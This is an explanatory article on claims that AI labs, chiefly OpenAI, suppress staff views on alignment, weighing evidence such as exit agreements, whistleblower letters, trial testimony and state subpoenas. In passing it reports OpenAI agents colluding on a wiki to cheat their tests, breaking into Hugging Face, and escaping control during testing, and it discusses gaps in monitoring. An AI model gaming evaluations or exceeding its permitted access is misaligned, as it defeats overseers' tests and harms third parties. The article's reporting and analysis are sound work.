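# Do AI companies suppress their employees' views on alignment? The claims and how to assess them

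## What does it mean to say that an AI company suppresses views on alignment?

Since 2024, current and former employees of companies that develop advanced AI have accused their employers of keeping them from speaking freely about the technology's dangers. People in the field call these companies AI labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI, which has drawn most of the accusations, responds that it protects sensitive information and welcomes debate about risk.

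Much of the argument concerns alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and the research on that problem. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run it on enormous numbers of examples and tasks and strengthen whatever scores well, and the model can learn to score well in ways that nobody wanted. The industry calls this misalignment. From May 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) took over a largely dormant German programming wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Researchers disagree about how much worse misalignment will get as systems grow more capable, and about whether present methods can contain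 it.

Staff at an AI lab know things about alignment that outsiders cannot easily find out. They watch models misbehave in training, read the logs, and in some cases attend the meetings where managers set release dates. As of September 2026, Nolan notes, no US law obliged OpenAI to disclose an incident like the one on the wiki, though the EU's AI Act may have. Even outsiders invited in by a company see only part of the evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, and OpenAI then let three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigate. They had six days of supervised access and did not see all of the models' output, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups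 must weigh how hard they press a lab against the risk of losing access to it. An insider's opinion about alignment is therefore evidence in itself, even when she cannot say what it is based on.

### What the accusation can mean

People use "suppression" for at least six different practices. The most direct is forbidding employees to say something, by contract or instruction. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing specified information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with publicly available facts, and OpenAI's exit agreements contained such clauses until 2024. A company can also punish employees after they speak, by dismissing them, withholding a bonus or giving them dull work, and it needs no written rule to do so. A third practice is editing, where a lab that reviews research papers before release can ask for a softer conclusion or delay a paper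 until it no longer matters.

A company can also reward agreement without anyone intending it. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that the company's commercial prospects made those employees' equity worth millions of dollars. Some of them surely acted on principle, but outsiders can't tell which. Hiring can produce agreement even more easily. A lab that recruits people who already think its approach to alignment is sound will have little dissent to suppress, and people who think the whole enterprise is reckless will probably not apply.

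Then there is overruling. An employee says that a plan is unsafe, a manager hears her out, and the plan goes ahead.

Forbidding, punishing and editing are suppression in a strict sense. Each makes a person who holds a view less likely to voice it, or less able to reach an audience with it, by some means other than argument. Rewards are a borderline case, because someone who hopes for promotion may keep a doubt to himself. Hiring shapes which views exist inside the company. It can distort what the public hears as badly as a ban on speaking does, but it needs a different remedy, because people who never joined have no agreement to be released from.

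A company can discourage employees from sharing their views without intending to. A lawyer who drafts a broad NDA to protect model designs may have no interest in anyone's opinions, but staff who are unsure what it covers will say less than the contract allows. This is a chilling effect, in which people keep quiet because they fear consequences, whether or not anyone would punish them. The audience also matters, since a lab may tolerate blunt criticism on its internal message boards but respond harshly to the same words in a newspaper.

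### Heard and overruled: the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) saw the messages and described the exchange in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times report that DT Next carried at length. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no further security protocols.

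Events proved them right. OpenAI had missed several warning signs before the breach, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, according to the company's own technical report as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) found in the same report that OpenAI did not know its agents had got into Hugging Face until a week later. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

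On the facts that Frenkel and colleagues give, this was mostly not suppression. The two employees wrote to the people who could act, and were overruled. The headline's word "ignored" is not quite right either, because the executives replied and gave a reason, however poor it looks now. Frenkel and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI punished the two or told them to stop. Managers have to make decisions, and many of the warnings they overrule presumably come to nothing and never reach a newspaper.

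However, although nothing restricted what the employees could tell their executives, they were not authorised to speak publicly. In August 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar asked OpenAI how it had monitored the agents, and whether models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the two warnings, according to a later letter from twenty House Democrats described in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). The executives' decision to overrule the employees would not by itself have hidden their view from the public, but for months the public had no way of learning that anyone had held it.

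OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues, and he acknowledged "a need to move faster". He did not dispute the e-mails in the remarks the Times quoted. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its reporters disclose.

### Views and information

Companies may lawfully guard information such as a model's design, code and unpublished test results, and even the employees who have campaigned hardest for a right to speak accept that trade secrets deserve protection. A statement like "This plan for controlling the model will fail" is a view rather than information of that kind, and on its own it gives a competitor nothing to copy.

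Good opinions about alignment depend on information. An engineer who says only that her employer's monitoring is poor sounds like any other employee with a grievance. To persuade people, she has to say which tests went unmonitored and what the models did in them, which means disclosing confidential information. A company that strictly enforces confidentiality can therefore suppress views without ever mentioning them. Conversely, an employee who did leak a secret can present the resulting discipline as punishment for an opinion. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it said that they had mishandled sensitive information, and the researchers called that reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

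In the German wiki case, the alleged suppression concerned information about an incident. According to Nolan's summary, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known of the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agents Hijacked A German Website Months Before Hugging Face Breach* gives a milder account of the same Reuters reporting. It says that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to find out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and that other employees, including members of the legal team, opposed widening the inquiry. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, but that denial does not address the claim about executives. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry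 had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

If the harsher account is right, OpenAI's staff had to keep quiet about an event, but in neither account did anyone at the company tell them what to think of it. Concealing an incident may well be worse than suppressing an opinion, but it is a different charge, and evidence for it does not necessarily support the claim that a company suppresses views.

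### Which way the pressure runs

Lab leaders have sometimes sounded alarmed about AI themselves, although most people who hear the accusation picture a company that wants its staff to sound calmer than they are. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they kept it short because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman was one of more than 300 signatories. By autumn 2026, some executives at the top labs were among those calling for measures to avert disaster.

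In a company whose chief executive talks about extinction, employees who think the danger is overblown may be the ones whose views are unwelcome. A researcher on an alignment team also has personal reasons not to say that the team's problem is nearly solved. The complaints that became public in 2024 and 2026 were about the suppression of warnings, which could mean that less worried employees rarely face such pressure, or that they seldom write open letters.

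### The "Right to Warn" letter

The first statement of the charge against the industry, not just one employer, appeared on 4 June 2024. It came at a bad time for OpenAI, which had recently lost Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of its superalignment team (which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people). A week earlier, OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own board members, as VentureBeat noted.

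Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, but all four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The only named signatory still employed at a lab was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

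The signatories start from what the labs know and the public does not: what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work, how likely various harms are. Labs have only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. That leaves employees among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower protection does not fill the gap, because it centres on illegal conduct and many of the risks in question break no law. The signatories asked the labs to commit to four things:

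1. To make and enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk, and not to retaliate against such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits (such as company shares that an employee has already earned).
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in public as well as inside, so long as staff protect trade secrets.
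4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The request about confidential information is the contentious one, because it covers secrets as well as views. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly that it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive discussions. The letter's signatories accept that staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should try it first. I think Achiam's worry about trust applies to any such promise, even with these limits, because the employee still decides when the process has failed.

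The four requests would have let the two OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring also take their warning to the board, a regulator or an independent body, but none of the requests would oblige a lab to act on a warning.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and it did not dispute any particular request. It also had an anonymous hotline for employees, according to Platformer. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reported the company's response two months later to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement provisions in May and that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. These measures largely meet the request about criticism and partly meet the one about channels,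 but they leave open what happens to an employee who takes a concern to the public.

Platformer complained that the letter had so little in it. In a New York Times article that NZ Herald carried, members of the group had accused OpenAI of "hardball tactics" against staff who wanted to speak. But the only specific safety complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might forbid them to say more. The lack of detail is weak evidence either way, because one would expect it both from gagged employees and from employees with nothing specific to report. Nanda said that he had no particular warning to give about his current or former employers and had signed to support the principle.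 Platformer also noticed that the signatories had little to say about what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for that, because they could have discussed it without giving away anyone's secrets.

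## What evidence would show it, and how much is each kind worth?

Most evidence in this dispute is about as ambiguous as the missing detail in the "Right to Warn" letter. A dismissal, a resignation or a leaked e-mail supports the accusation only to the extent that it would be unlikely at a company that lets its staff speak.

### Three questions about a policy

Someone who says that a company has a policy of suppressing its employees' views is making three claims at once, and any of them can fail separately:

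1. Did a rule exist? (An unwritten instruction from a manager counts.)
2. Did the company apply it?
3. Did it change what people said?

A document can settle whether a rule existed. A signed agreement with a clause against criticism proves that the clause existed, even if the company later denies it. But the agreement doesn't show that anyone ever invoked the clause, or that the employee had any criticism to make. Nor does a lack of enforcement show that the clause was harmless, since it may have deterred employees from speaking in the first place.

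An anecdote shows what happened to one person on one occasion, and it can be true without there being any policy behind it. One example came up in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. Years earlier, Musk had called an intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety at a company meeting. Achiam told the jury about the insult, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Colleagues had given him a trophy in the shape of a golden donkey's backside after the incident, and the judge let the jury see a photograph of it, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*. Achiam later objected to the "Right to Warn" letter and is now OpenAI's chief futurist.

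Musk, one of the most powerful people at OpenAI, abused Achiam, a junior employee, for raising a safety concern. However, the story contains no rule against challenging Musk, Achiam's colleagues gave him a prize for doing it, and the abuse doesn't seem to have made him any quieter.

Anecdotes begin to be evidence of a policy when they describe the same mechanism. If ten former employees separately describe the same form with the same sentence in it, the form very probably exists. Ten complaints about unpleasant managers are weaker evidence of a policy, because each manager may have been acting on their own.

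### The kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

The table gives a rough grade to each kind of evidence on each question. No kind does well on all three.

| Evidence | Did a rule exist? | Did the company apply it? | Did it change what people said? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | Strong | None | Weak |
| Internal messages | Fair | Strong | Fair |
| Sworn testimony | Fair | Strong, if first-hand | Strong, for the witness's own choices |
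| Written policy | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Named account | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| Anonymous account | Weak | Weak, unless documents support it | Weak |
| Pattern of departures | None | Weak | Weak |
| Silence | None | None | Very weak |

**Signed contracts** rank first because both sides can keep a copy and neither can quietly rewrite it. They mislead when people generalise from them, since one person's agreement may differ from her colleague's, a template may never have gone out, and the company may since have released everyone from the clause. A plan for a contract is weaker evidence. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists a trial exhibit from November 2015, an e-mail from Sam Altman to Musk about the lab they were planning. Altman proposed that any technology that might endanger humanity should need the board's consent before release, and that researchers'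 employment contracts should refer to this rule. The e-mail is good evidence of what Altman intended a month before OpenAI existed, but it does not show that any researcher signed such a contract. The proposed rule was also about releasing technology, not about speaking.

**Internal messages** are valuable because people write them at the time and for colleagues. The e-mails that two OpenAI employees sent to executives about poor monitoring leave little doubt that they warned the executives and got an answer. But somebody always chooses which messages outsiders see, and a genuine message can contain a false story. In July 2018 Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk who later sat on OpenAI's board, e-mailed him a rumour about Google DeepMind. According to the rumour, some staff there talked over Twitter because they feared that the lab's head, Demis Hassabis, might spy on their e-mail, and some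 met in a London coffee shop without their phones. The e-mail is Exhibit 819 in the later copy of Field's list at techyes.pages.dev (2026).

If true, the rumour would be striking evidence of a chilling effect at DeepMind. But Zilis said she heard it from Altman, a founder of a rival lab, and one other friend. The exhibit proves that DeepMind's competitors were passing the story around.

**Sworn testimony** is given under threat of prosecution for lying, and the other side's lawyers can question the witness. It is most useful for learning people's reasons, which documents rarely reveal. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in a letter that appeared to show near-unanimous support for him. Later testimony showed that at least two people had signed for reasons other than confidence in Altman, which the letter did not reveal. Ilya Sutskever, who was on the board that had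 dismissed Altman, confirmed under oath in May 2026 that before signing he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he had backed the return to try to save the company from destruction, Fortune (2026) reported. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected safety to matter even less.

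Sworn testimony is weaker evidence, though, when the witness is repeating what others said. Tasha McCauley, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that she and others heard reports of Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The two men might have been steering opinion while staff made up their minds. But McCauley's account is secondhand, and it describes lobbying rather than threats.

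Witnesses were also recalling events from more than two years earlier. After two weeks of the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) identified no conclusive document, and the judge said the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal. The claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission and who had profited from it, so the verdict is not a finding about staff speech.

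**Written policies** are as good as contracts for showing that a rule existed on paper, but a company can usually change a policy on its own, and its lawyers know that outsiders may read it. A published promise of open debate is weak evidence of open debate, because a company that punished critics would be just as willing to publish one. An internal policy that restricts speech is stronger evidence, since the company gains nothing by pretending to have it.

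**Named accounts** put the speaker's reputation at risk and give the employer something specific to answer. In October 2025 Achiam publicly criticised OpenAI for serving subpoenas on advocacy groups, saying this was "possibly a risk to my whole career", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. His remark is good evidence that a senior employee thought criticism might end his career, but poor evidence that it would have, especially as he still worked there seven months later. He was head of mission alignment at the time, though, and a junior engineer might reasonably expect less tolerance.

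**Anonymous accounts** may be the only way to hear from current staff, who have the most to lose. But readers can't judge the speaker's position or motives, or tell whether two articles rely on the same person. What the reporter has seen matters more than how many sources she cites. The New York Times reporters who covered the monitoring warnings had seen the messages, so it hardly matters who supplied them.

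It is easy to count **departures** but hard to tell whether they are evidence of suppression. At the end of 2024 OpenAI told Campbell that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people in all areas). According to The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony, team members could look for other jobs at the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. She would count in a tally of safety staff who have quit OpenAI, although in that account nobody told her to keep quiet. Closing a team that studies risk is a decision about what work to fund, though it may well reduce what a company hears about risk.

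**Silence** ranks last because employees may keep quiet because they agree with the company, or because they are busy, bored or frightened. Surveys can sometimes distinguish these reasons. Silence also becomes more informative when the rules change. If a company cancels a clause that restricts criticism, and former staff who had said nothing for years begin to criticise the company within weeks, the clause was probably keeping them quiet.

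### The likelihood ratio, with invented numbers

People can agree that evidence is "strong" or "weak" and still disagree a lot about how much it is worth, so it helps to put numbers on one case. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. Multiplying the odds on the claim before seeing the evidence by the ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

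Every figure in this example is invented. A lab dismisses a researcher known for her outspoken views on alignment, and says she mishandled confidential information. Suppose that:

- before the news, a careful reader thinks there is a 20% chance that this lab retaliates against outspoken researchers;
- if it does, such a researcher has a 6% chance each year of being dismissed over information handling;
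- if it does not, her chance is 2%, because some people really do mishandle information.

The likelihood ratio is 6% ÷ 2% = 3. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and so:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 = \frac{3}{4}, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{3}{3+4} \approx 43\%$$

Suppose there are 1,000 outspoken researchers, 200 at labs that retaliate and 800 at labs that don't. In a year, the retaliating labs dismiss 12 of theirs over information handling (6%) and the other labs dismiss 16 (2%). Of the 28 researchers dismissed, 12 worked at a retaliating lab, which is 43%. Such a dismissal therefore raises the probability that the researcher's lab retaliates from 20% to 43%, so the lab still probably doesn't retaliate.

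The result depends heavily on the 2%, which is also the number outsiders are least able to estimate. Outspoken staff talk more to journalists, legislators and researchers elsewhere, so they have more chances to accidentally disclose confidential information, and a company that enforces its confidentiality rules fairly will catch more of them. If the 2% were 4% and everything else stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 1.5, the odds would become 3 to 8, and the probability would drop to 27%, not far above where the reader started.

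A company that retaliates against some employees will also dismiss others for ordinary reasons. In the original example, 4 (2% of 200) of the 12 dismissals at retaliating labs would have happened anyway, which leaves 8 out of 28 that were retaliation. So the chance that this lab retaliates is 43%, but the chance that it retaliated against this researcher is 29%. With the 4% figure, the chance that it retaliated against this researcher is 9%.

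This doesn't mean that real dismissals are probably innocent. A reader who starts at 50% instead of 20% ends at 75% on the original figures. Details of the case can also change the ratio much more than the dismissal alone does. Signs of pretext matter most, such as a company overlooking the same breach by someone who never criticised it.

### Missing denominators

The 6% and the 2% are rates, and public evidence supplies almost nothing except numerators. Newspapers report on the outspoken researcher who lost her job, but rarely on outspoken researchers who kept theirs or quiet employees dismissed for the same offence. Without counts of these other groups, nobody can calculate either rate. Counts of departures have the same gap. Ten resignations from a safety team are hard to interpret without knowing whether the team had twelve members or two hundred, and how often the company's other engineers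 leave.

A high count of reported problems can be a good sign. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the state has repeated widely. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, and a lab with worse monitoring might have found fewer cases. Internal safety complaints are similar. If staff have filed hundreds, the lab may be reckless, or its staff may not be afraid to complain, and a lab with no complaints should probably worry us more.

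### Shared sources

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. In the invented example, a second, independent dismissal with a ratio of 3 would raise the 43% to 69%, but a second newspaper article about the first dismissal should leave it at 43%. Three dismissals from one investigation by one manager are stronger evidence than one dismissal, but much weaker than three independent ones.

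News reports often copy one another, so it is easy to miss that several share one source. The two accounts of whether OpenAI's staff had to keep quiet about the German wiki both rely on the same Reuters reporting. Official documents also copy one another. After the Hugging Face breach, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman, and Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, six of the subpoena's sixteen requests repeat the letter almost word for word. The similar wording shows that lawyers borrowed from each other, but not whether their suspicion is right.

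### Motives

Nearly everyone who gives evidence has a stake in it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) noted that Musk stood to gain if his suit hindered OpenAI, which competes with his company xAI. Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, has co-founded another AI company. People who have been dismissed usually want vindication and sometimes want compensation. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and has lawsuits to defend against.

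A person's motive is a reason to check their claim, but it doesn't weaken a genuine contract as evidence. Motive matters most when we have only someone's word, and then statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Murati's testimony that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others suited Musk. But she also said that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, which did not, and that makes the rest of her testimony easier to trust. For the same reason, OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times is more believable than anything it has said about its own openness.

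### What compulsion can add

Companies publish what suits them and employees reveal only what they feel safe revealing, so a lot of the evidence stays private. Courts and prosecutors can demand it. If a lawsuit goes ahead, each side must also give the other relevant documents, in a stage called discovery.

California is trying this against OpenAI. At the end of September 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the subpoena concerns cybersecurity incidents and risks. The document does not mention employees' freedom to speak. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

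On 16 November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about the safety of its testing, creating a public nuisance, and obstructing the state's investigation. According to a passage of the complaint that The Vanguard takes from CyberScoop, OpenAI had responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, that the company had also left "detailed questions" about the incidents unanswered. The complaint, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), says the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency".

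*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Pusateri denied the company had stonewalled and said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company decides what to present in a briefing, while a subpoena is supposed to reach documents that nobody wrote with the attorney general in mind. If the complaint describes OpenAI's answer correctly, the state had received no internal messages by mid-November, and those are where one would look for warnings from staff.

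No court has ruled on any of this, and a complaint is only one side's account. An official accusation can rest on little first-hand knowledge, as Florida's suit against OpenAI shows. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. But in the complaint, the office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that the state believes the allegation but doesn't vouch for it first-hand. Until documents or witnesses support the allegation, it should hardly change the view of a reader who already knew that former employees had made similar ones.

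Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the California case might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

Even a full trial might produce only limited evidence about suppression. California argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, so its lawyers have good reason to look for warnings that staff sent and executives overruled, like the two employees' e-mails about monitoring. They have much less reason to ask whether other employees noticed the same problem and were afraid to mention it.

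The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued on 20 August, comes closer. It orders OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised any concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce the related documents. The request has no date limit. A complete answer would supply one of the missing denominators, the number of people who raised such concerns. Investigators could then work out what share of them later lost their jobs, and compare it with the share among similar staff who raised none.

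The same request could make staff more cautious about reporting problems. To comply, OpenAI has to give a state government a list of everyone who complained, with contact details, and an engineer may not want to be on it. The fifteen attorneys general had asked OpenAI in a letter to ensure that no staff suffer for protected whistleblowing, The Next Web reports, but the letter was not binding.

Companies can also use subpoenas. OpenAI issued the ones that Achiam criticised while it was defending itself against Musk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that OpenAI demanded his communications with former OpenAI employees about a California AI bill. The head of another group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had asked for all the group's communications with former OpenAI employees. Calvin called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied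 that the company wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were behind its critics, The Decoder reported. Even if Kwon's explanation is the whole truth, any former employee who had written to either group in confidence now had to consider that OpenAI's lawyers might read what they wrote.

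## What have AI companies' non-disparagement agreements said?

Non-disparagement agreements are the best-documented part of this dispute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all had staff sign promises not to criticise them, and each company acknowledged this only after someone made it public. The terms varied considerably, and OpenAI's were the harshest.

### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

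When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, outsiders could only guess at the reasons, because former employees would not talk. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, explained their silence in Vox on 17 May. She had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff, and it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Five days later she published a second article, based on more of the company's documents. The system worked like this:

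1. OpenAI paid staff partly in "profit participation units", a form of equity that entitled them to a share of future profits. The units vested over time, and employees assumed that vested units were as safe as salary they had already received.
2. The employment contract contained a line about leaving. An employee who refused to sign a "general release" at that point would give up her units, including the vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over things that have already happened.
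3. When she left, OpenAI sent her a letter saying that she had to sign the release within 60 days to keep her vested units.
4. The release itself went well beyond lawsuits. It bound her never to criticise OpenAI and to keep the agreement secret, so that even admitting it existed was a breach.
5. Signing did not put the units out of danger. If she broke the terms later, she could still lose all of them, according to a passage of Piper's article that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

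The detail about the employment contract comes from a comment on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter had not seen the contracts and was relying on Piper's reporting. If the description is right, new employees had almost no warning, because a general release does not normally include a lifelong ban on criticism. They would learn of the ban when they were already leaving, with years of pay at stake.

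She also had to decide quickly. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the release expired after seven days (the 60 days were in the letter), according to her second article, as excerpted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. That left little time to find a lawyer who understands unusual equity in a private company.

One former employee got legal advice and declined the first version. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that it could prevent him from selling them. OpenAI's equity did not trade on any exchange, so staff could sell only when the company arranged a sale, and for most people, a unit they can never sell is not much better than one they have lost.

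### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to organise the "Right to Warn" letter, worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024. He told Vox he had lost trust in the company's leaders' ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement and was prepared to lose all his vested equity. According to the New York Times, it was worth about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned.

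Because he had not signed, he was free to talk about the choice OpenAI had given him, and Piper's reporting followed. Piper wrote only that most former employees gave in, though some retellings claim that everyone before him signed. The man who sought legal advice had at least refused the first version.

Kokotajlo's case helps explain how the agreement stayed hidden for so long. People who signed it could not mention it, and those who refused believed they would lose all the equity they had earned. Only people willing to give up a fortune could therefore safely expose it, and OpenAI had few of them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the weeks after Piper's articles, says that hundreds of former employees were under the ban and that many current employees did not know about it.

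Staff's ignorance of the agreement matters when we judge what they agreed to. An engineer who joined OpenAI in 2022 might have asked former employees what leaving the company was like, but they could not have told her about the agreement.

### Whose signatures were on the documents

The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

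Nobody has disproved OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled a departing employee's vested units. But this is a weaker defence than it sounds, because if the threat of cancellation persuaded nearly everyone to sign, OpenAI would rarely have needed to carry it out.

Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to assess. Vox's documents included a letter telling a departing employee to sign or lose her units, signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, its head of personnel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman himself signed the founding papers, dated April 2023, of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' units or block their sale.

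Altman's signature proves that he approved the power, though not that he had read the passage or knew his staff were using it to obtain promises of silence. Chief executives sign many documents, and his statement could be literally true of the exit process. But his apology described the provision as something he had not known about, without mentioning that he had signed off on the power that made the threat credible.

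The other signatures may matter more, because they rule out the possibility that a junior lawyer added an aggressive clause to a form without anyone senior seeing it. Kwon told Vox that OpenAI's team had noticed the problem about a month before the article, and he took responsibility for the company not catching it earlier. By his account, too, people at OpenAI knew about the wording before the public did, and former staff were still bound by it when Piper published.

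### The release, and the problem of checking it

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless the obligation was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Former employees who had negotiated such a promise therefore stayed bound, and they are more likely to have been senior.

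Some observers doubted that everyone had received the memo. A comment in *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had not said "all". The commenter suspected that the company had left out prominent safety researchers. Anyone left out would still be forbidden to mention the agreement, so the public would not hear from them.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a way around this. Some internet companies used to publish a "warrant canary", a statement that no authority had ever forced them to hand over customers' data. If a company received a secret order, it could not announce it, but it could delete the statement, and attentive readers would infer that an order had arrived. Similarly, former OpenAI staff could state publicly that they were free to criticise the company, and readers could note who had not. Few people had confirmed their release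 from non-disparagement agreements when the post appeared.

The method is clever, but it gives weak evidence about any one person, because a former employee might not have seen the request or might not want to join a public argument about her old employer. OpenAI's later assurance to Senator Grassley that it had voided the provisions is better evidence. One former employee who was still bound and willing to say so could have embarrassed OpenAI in front of a senator who was already asking questions.

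### Anthropic's severance agreements

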